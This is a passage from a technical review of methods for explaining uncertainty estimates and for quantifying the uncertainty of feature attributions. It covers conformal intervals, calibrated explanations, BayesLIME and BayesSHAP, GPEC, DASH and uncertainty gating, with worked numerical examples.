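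Their results again depend on the estimate being explained. They compared two models of electricity use with almost equal average errors (0.127 and 0.130) and found that dependence between hours played a much larger role in one, a general-purpose forecaster called Chronos. But for Chronos, two ways of estimating the entropy from simulated forecasts gave substantially different answers.

### Estimates that already use labels

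If the estimate uses labels, its explanation can reflect how often the model is wrong. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) attributes the width of a conformal prediction interval, a range that contains a numerical outcome at a chosen rate, to the input features. The value of a set of features is the width of the interval from a model trained on only those features. Suppose an outcome equals 2x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent and normal with variance 1. With plenty of data, a 90% interval is 8.06 wide when neither feature is known, 4.65 with x₁, 7.36 with x₂ and 3.29 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, x₁ narrows the interval by 3.74 and x₂ by 1.03.

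The simplest kind of conformal prediction gives every case an interval of the same width, so every case gets the same explanation. Explaining why one patient's interval is wider than another's requires a version whose width adapts to the input. The method can also attribute one end of the interval, such as the highest likely level of a river, to the features. It applies only to numerical outcomes, and an exact calculation requires a new model for every set of features, or 1,024 models for ten features. Sampling the orders in which features are added reduces this number. Because the intervals come from retrained models, the attributions show which features make the outcome predictable for that training method. A finished black box may use those features differently.

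Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, keep the finished classifier and use labelled cases to calibrate it. Their method begins with the Venn-Abers interval from p₀ to p₁, the two probabilities obtained by adding the new case to the labelled ones with each label in turn, and combines them into one probability:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

It then changes one feature at a time to other values from the data and recalculates the interval for each altered case. The feature's weight is p minus the average calibrated probability of the altered cases. Replacing that average with the altered cases' average p₀ and then their average p₁ gives the two ends of an interval around the weight.

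For example, suppose that 82 of 100 labelled patients with z = 3 have label 1, as in world B above, but that only ten labelled patients have z = 1, six of them with label 1. At (1, 1), p is 0.81. Changing x₁ to 0 gives z = 1, where p₀ is 0.55, p₁ is 0.64 and the combined probability is 0.58. The weight of x₁ is therefore 0.23, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27. The interval is fairly wide because few labelled patients have z = 1. It doesn't include uncertainty about the 0.81, which the formula treats as exact. In world A, x₁ would have a different weight for the same classifier because the label frequencies are different.

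In one of Löfström and colleagues' examples, a patient's calibrated probability of diabetes was about 0.6. The patient's glucose level raised it by about 0.11. The interval for blood pressure's effect included zero, so it wasn't clear whether blood pressure mattered. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a quicker version of the method that gives up some of this detail.

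Some uncertainty estimates are already sums over features, so they need no separate explanation method. One example is the score that Wang and colleagues built from reconstruction errors. In the earlier example, x₁ contributes 0.07 to the score of 0.2 and x₂ contributes 0.13.

### Does added uncertainty reach the right feature?

Researchers have tested these explanations in many ways, which makes the results hard to compare. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose a common set of tests, including one for a property they call conveyance. The tester moves one feature four standard deviations above its average, which should make the model less certain, and checks whether that feature rises in the explanation's ranking. The score is the improvement in rank divided by the old rank, so a move from fourth place to first scores 0.75 and a fall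 from second to sixth scores −2.

They applied the tests to a method that computes an explanation for each member of an ensemble and uses the variance of a feature's attributions as that feature's share of the uncertainty. On wine-quality data, the score was about 0.7 with integrated gradients and two similar methods, −0.5 with SHAP and −2.0 with LIME. The SHAP and LIME versions sampled altered inputs at random, so their attributions varied even when the model did not, and the method counted this noise as uncertainty. On handwritten digits, where the researchers inverted patches of the image, every method had a negative score. They could not tell whether the attributions or the test caused the negative scores.

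Another drawback of using only the variances is that they can be positive even when the models agree on the output. In the two-member ensemble from the previous section, both models give the same log-odds at (1, 1). But the attributions are 2 and 1 for one model and 1 and 2 for the other, so each feature gets a variance of 0.25. The covariance between the attributions cancels these variances, but a list with one number per feature leaves it out.

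A low conveyance score may also come from a flaw in the uncertainty estimator. If x₁ in the small classifier rises from 1 to 5, the entropy falls from 0.28 bits to less than 0.001, even if such a patient is very unusual. A correct explanation of this entropy cannot show that x₁ has made the prediction less certain. In their own test, Watson and colleagues added a little noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and the altered feature did get large attributions, some positive and some negative.

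Watson and colleagues also offer a guarantee about the attributions. One computes a feature's attribution for, say, 999 cases not used in training and takes the 50th and 950th smallest values. If a new case comes from the same source, its attribution lies between these two values with at least 90% probability. A narrow range around zero suggests that the feature rarely affects the model's uncertainty. The guarantee does not cover the label, and it holds even if the entropy is badly calibrated.

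### Choosing the next measurement

Explaining an uncertainty estimate can help decide which missing measurement to obtain. Watson and colleagues simulated this with ten features, five of which determined how noisy the outcome was. They trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors, then ranked the features by their attributions for the second model. With half of the data missing, the ranking had a 0.68 probability of placing a feature that affected the noise above one that didn't, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The second model had learned from labelled examples, so its uncertainty estimates were based on the first model's real errors.

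A clinic could likewise average the size of each feature's attributions over past patients to decide which feature to measure first in a new patient. The new patient's own attributions can't help, since calculating them requires the missing values. If the uncertainty instead comes from a lack of training data, the developer could attribute an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty to the input features and use the results to look for groups of patients who are rare in the training set.

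Such choices depend on the order of the features, which may stay the same even when the estimate is wrong. In the small classifier, x₁ comes first both before and after recalibration. A rule for when to stop measuring, however, depends on the value of the entropy. If the clinic stops once the entropy is below 0.5 bits, it would stop at (1, 1) with the original classifier but run another test with the recalibrated one, which gives an entropy of 0.69 bits there.

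## How uncertain are the explanations themselves?

A clinic that uses attributions to choose its next measurement needs a reliable ranking of the features. Attributions vary for several reasons. The table shows how much each one can change the SHAP attribution of x₁ at (1, 1) for a small classifier, z = 2x₁ + x₂. All values are on the probability scale.

| What may vary | Two possibilities | Attribution of x₁ |
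|---|---|---|
| Order in which features are added | x₁ first or second | 0.381 or 0.222 |
| Baseline | (0, 0) or (−1, −1) | 0.301 or 0.684 |
| Model that training happens to produce | z = 2x₁ + x₂ or z = x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.301 or 0.151 |
| True relation, when data are limited | log-odds of z or z/2 | 0.301 or 0.213 |

The attribution in the bottom row comes from the best possible model, which a developer with little data cannot identify. Most methods for putting error bars on explanations cover only one or two of these sources of uncertainty, so an interval can be very narrow even when the uncertainty from the other sources is large.

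### Random sampling

With two features, we can try both orders, but with thirty features we have to draw orders at random. If we drew them at random for the small classifier too, x₁ would contribute 0.381 in about half of the draws and 0.222 in the rest. These contributions have a standard deviation of 0.080, so the average over n orders has a standard error of 0.080/√n. The intervals below assume that the sampled average equals its true value of 0.301. The classifier is calibrated in world A and overconfident in world B.

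| Random orders | Standard error | 95% interval | Right in world A | Right in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.286 to 0.317 | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.300 to 0.303 | 95.3% | 81.8% |

More orders shrink the interval towards a single point, but the chance that the prediction is right does not move.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured sampling variation by running the same explanation method many times on a fixed model. For LIME, about 69% of the inputs they examined in a diabetes dataset had almost the same feature ranking in every run, while the rankings for the rest varied noticeably. Important features did not have more precise scores, and the correlation between a feature's attribution and its spread averaged only 0.13.

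### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

One can also estimate the sampling error from a single run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, did this by treating the linear regression in LIME and Kernel SHAP as a Bayesian model:

y = φ·z′ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π).

Here y is the classifier's probability for an altered copy, z′ records which features are present, φ holds the attributions, and π is the weight that LIME or Kernel SHAP gives the copy. The error ε stands for the misfit between the linear model and the classifier, and it can be larger for copies with little weight. The method starts with a vague prior distribution for φ and σ² and updates it with the query results. The posterior distribution is

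φ | σ², queries ~ N(φ̂, σ²V),

where φ̂ is the usual LIME or Kernel SHAP estimate and V shrinks as the number of queries grows. Repeated draws from this distribution give a 95% credible interval for each attribution. The two versions are called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

The width of the interval determines how many queries one needs. If W is the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval, the number is about

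N = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/1.96)²],

where s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many queries. When all copies of the small classifier's input count equally, the best linear fit misses each probability by 0.040. The formula then gives 244 queries for W = 0.01 and about 24,400 for W = 0.001, although four queries would settle the matter here because only four different copies exist. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the number needed at the stricter settings ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image.

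Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 queries and checking whether they contained the value that the same method gave with 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%. The intervals therefore cover the result of querying the same model many more times with the same settings, but they don't account for the linear model's misfit, which BayesLIME reports separately. In the small example, that misfit stays at 0.040 however many queries one makes.

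Putting an interval around an estimate also doesn't make the estimate stable. In the reruns by Madaan and colleagues, BayesLIME's feature rankings varied far more than LIME's on the diabetes data (0.862 compared with 0.160, where 0 means the same ranking every time). Slack and colleagues had found their methods 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, but they compared explanations of slightly different inputs and chose the queries with a procedure that favours the most informative copies.

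Neither method varies the baseline. With (−1, −1) as the baseline, x₁ adds 0.684 whether it comes first or second, so the sampling error is zero, but the attribution is more than twice what it is with a baseline of (0, 0). An analyst who can't decide between baselines, or between greying out patches of an image and blurring them, has to repeat the explanation with each option and report the range, which covers only the options tried. If the baseline is a population of reference inputs, the attribution is by definition an average over them, and drawing them at random only adds to the sampling error.

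### Complicated decision boundaries

Even explanations without sampling error can differ sharply between similar patients. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who get the same diagnosis. The decision boundary winds back and forth near them, so the gradient is largest for cholesterol in one patient and for sodium in the other.

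Their method, GPEC, uses a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function at one point from its values at similar points. One first explains a set of inputs X. The uncertainty of an attribution at a new input x* is then

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(X, x*)ᵀ [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*),

where k measures how similar two inputs are, K holds the similarities among the inputs in X, and σ² is the sampling variance of their explanations, which BayesLIME can supply. If X has only one input and k(x*, x*) is 1, this becomes 1 − k²/(1 + σ²). With σ² = 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.26, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.77.

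The similarity depends on the shape of the boundary. For two points on the boundary, it is exp(−λd), where d is the distance between them along the boundary and λ is a constant. For other inputs, GPEC averages this similarity over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to those near each input. A winding boundary makes d larger, which lowers the similarity and raises the uncertainty. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of straight pieces always lowers the similarity.

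The variance therefore covers both sampling error and how far an explanation may differ from those of its neighbours. Its size depends on λ and the other settings of the similarity measure. The method takes the boundary from the classifier and uses no true labels, so a smooth boundary in the wrong place still gives low uncertainty.

### Retraining the model

BayesLIME and GPEC explain a single fixed classifier. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues instead trained many models of the same type, changing the random starting point and the subset of training examples, and computed the variance of each attribution across them. On census income data, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as large for inputs on which the models disagreed or were unsure to an unusual degree. Integrated gradients also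 varied more on such inputs, but SmoothGrad did not.

They also proved that the Shapley values of an averaged model equal the average of its members' Shapley values. In the table at the start, the two features have log-odds attributions of 2 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 2 in the second, so a classifier that averages the models' log-odds gives each feature an attribution of 1.5.

The variance reflects the models that one training procedure tends to produce. Like any measure of disagreement within an ensemble, it does not capture errors that the models share.

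### The explanation of the best possible model

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses limited data by changing the target to the explanation of the optimal model, which has the lowest expected loss on the whole population. If the true relation is among the models considered, the optimal model outputs the true probabilities. Nobody knows which model is optimal, so the paper proposes three ways to build a set that contains that model's explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

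The frequentist method requires a number ε such that, with 95% probability, every model's average loss on the training data is within ε of its expected loss. The optimal model has the lowest expected loss, so its training loss is then at most 2ε above the best-fitting model's, with the gap between training and expected loss contributing at most ε for each of the two models. The method therefore finds the smallest and largest attribution among all models whose training loss is within 2ε of the best-fitting model's.

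The Bayesian method draws models from a posterior distribution, explains each one, and drops the most extreme explanations at both ends. Drawing exactly from the posterior is usually impossible for neural networks, so the conformal method uses only the prior. It draws a hypothetical true model, uses it to generate new labels for the real inputs, trains a second model on those labels, and measures the gap between the two models' explanations. After many repetitions, it takes the gap that 95% of the trials stay below and uses it as the margin around the explanation of the model trained on the real labels.

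Marx and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 100 examples and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They also tried measuring uncertainty by the spread of explanations among refitted models.

| Method | Sets containing the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of refitted models | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |
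| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The refitted models agreed much more closely with one another than with the truth. One probable reason is that the fitting method, ridge regression, tends to share weight between correlated features in each refit. The Bayesian sets depend on a good prior, and their coverage fell to 75.1% when the prior's mean was wrong. The conformal sets' coverage stayed above 95% in the same test, although their guarantee also assumes the right prior.

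These sets are computed from true labels, and they describe the world more than the classifier in use. In world B, the optimal model gives x₁ an attribution of 0.213 at (1, 1), while the hospital's overconfident classifier still gives it 0.301. Marx and colleagues also allow the "explanation" to be the model's average prediction for one input, which is the probability of label 1 when the labels are 0 and 1. A set for that quantity quantifies uncertainty about a prediction, and no attributions are needed to compute it. With enough data, the set would shrink toward 0.953 in world A and 0.818 in world B.

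### Conformal guarantees for pixels and data sources

More recent conformal methods set aside examples to calibrate the explanation of an existing model. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) guarantee that a selection of pixels is enough to preserve the classifier's label. For each calibration image, they keep only the pixels that score above a threshold, set the rest to a baseline, and find the highest threshold at which the classifier still gives the original label. They then choose a single threshold low enough for about 90% of the calibration images and use it to select pixels in new images.

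For the small classifier at (1, 1), x₁ alone preserves label 1, so the highest threshold that works is x₁'s log-odds attribution, 2. At (0.2, 1), the attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and x₂ alone is enough, so the highest threshold that works is 1. A threshold of 1 works for both inputs.

The guarantee limits the probability of leaving out a pixel that the classifier needs to give its original label. Adding less important pixels could in principle change a complicated network's label back. The method compares the classifier only with itself, so it requires no true labels and preserves a wrong diagnosis as reliably as a right one.

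Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, do use true labels. They study models that combine several kinds of data (modalities) and define a modality's attribution as its Shapley share of the reduction in prediction loss. This attribution can't be calculated for a new patient, whose label is unknown, so they predict an interval for it. They train a separate model for every combination of modalities on half of the labelled data, compute the attributions on the other half, and fit upper and lower limits that depend on the input.

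We can apply the idea to the features of the small classifier without retraining it. For patients at (1, 1), x₁ reduces the logarithmic loss by 0.42 when the true label is 1 and increases it by 1.58 when the label is 0. We can then compute an interval for this reduction that leaves out 5% of these patients at each end. In world A, 4.7% of them have label 0, so the interval contains only 0.42. In world B, 18.2% have label 0, so the interval runs from −1.58 to 0.42.

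No method can guarantee useful coverage for each exact input, so Chandy and colleagues prove a weaker result for groups of inputs that the fitted limits are flexible enough to describe. Coverage in such a group is at least the target minus a correction, which comes from the penalty on the limits' complexity.

### Why correlated features have no perfect ranking

More data narrows the intervals of Marx and colleagues when there is one best model. If several models are equally good, more data cannot choose between them. A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, shows what this means for rankings of features that are collinear, or strongly correlated. No ranking can be all of the following:

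- faithful, placing one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger;
- stable, staying the same whichever model training produces;
- complete, deciding every pair of features without ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with SHAP's property of the same name.

The theorem requires the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one possible model gives the first feature a larger attribution than the second, and at least one does the reverse. The models z = 2x₁ + x₂ and z = x₁ + 2x₂, for example, rank x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders.

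The proof is short. A complete ranking must put either x₁ or x₂ on top. If it is x₁, a stable ranking puts x₁ on top for both models, but a ranking faithful to z = x₁ + 2x₂ must put x₂ on top, which is a contradiction. If it is x₂, the other model leads to the same contradiction. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

These steps do not depend on correlation, but correlation makes opposing models likely to perform about equally well. If swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping them inside a model does not change its expected loss, so every model that relies more on x₁ has an equally good counterpart that relies more on x₂. Correlation alone does not guarantee such a counterpart. If the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is an imperfect copy of x₁, then with enough data the best models will all rely more on x₁.

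The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. One trains M models from different random starting points, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. For the two models above, both features get 1.5 on the log-odds scale at (1, 1), a tie. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to M. To keep the chance of putting two unequal features in the wrong order below 5%, one needs about

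M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference between their attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which requires 120 models.

In a simulation with groups of five correlated features, retraining reversed the order of a pair of features 16% to 19% of the time. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because it reduces only sampling error. Averaging over 25 models lowered the rate to between 3% and 4%, although the paper's executive summary reports a rate below 1%.

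DASH requires training data and many models, so an outside user of a black box cannot apply it. Its ranking also describes what a training procedure tends to produce rather than how one particular model decides. If a bank uses z = 2x₁ + x₂, then x₁ has twice the weight of x₂ in its decisions, and a tie would be the wrong explanation for a refused applicant, even though it correctly describes the training procedure. For users who need to explain one particular model, the paper recommends giving that model's SHAP values with a warning that they are unstable.

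### Predicting which explanations are unstable

Uncertainty about a prediction can help decide whether to show an explanation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high, because the model has seen too few similar cases. Where epistemic uncertainty is low, the kind of explanation depends on aleatoric uncertainty. The method uses feature importance if the classes are well separated and counterfactuals if they overlap, since a case with a different label is then usually close by.

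The evidence for using aleatoric uncertainty in this way was mixed. Across ten tabular datasets, the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the instability of SHAP values ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, depending on the dataset and the method of estimating the uncertainty. On a wine dataset, one estimate had a correlation of −0.31. Excluding the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.52.

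*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tested epistemic uncertainty more directly. It measured this uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability among the trees of a random forest, or among repeated runs of a neural network with dropout. A neural network needs about 50 runs, whereas LIME needed 5,000 queries per explanation. For logistic regression, the paper used the variance among 20 models trained on resampled data, and for gradient-boosted trees it used a random forest trained as a substitute. The method estimates uncertainty first and uses it to predict how stable the explanation will be, but does not infer uncertainty from the explanation.

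In one test, they divided cases into three groups by epistemic uncertainty, added the same small amounts of noise to all three, and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. On all three datasets, rankings changed most in the high-uncertainty group. In another test, they mixed ten levels of noise and called an explanation stable if its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.7. The middle column is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

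| Dataset | Stable among all cases | Stable after dropping the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

These gains are substantial for beans and rice, but they partly reflect the design of the test. Stronger noise makes the model more uncertain and the explanation less stable, so filtering by uncertainty also removes the noisiest cases. The comparison of three groups avoids this problem because the noise was the same for each. The method also failed in one combination, LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, where dropping the most uncertain half lowered the average rank correlation slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

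Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations are also more faithful where epistemic uncertainty is low, because removing the top SHAP features changed the log-odds more in those cases. This evidence is weaker, because the size of the change can differ between equally faithful explanations. In the small classifier, SHAP's attributions are exactly right at both (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the log-odds by 2 at the first input and by only 0.2 at the second.
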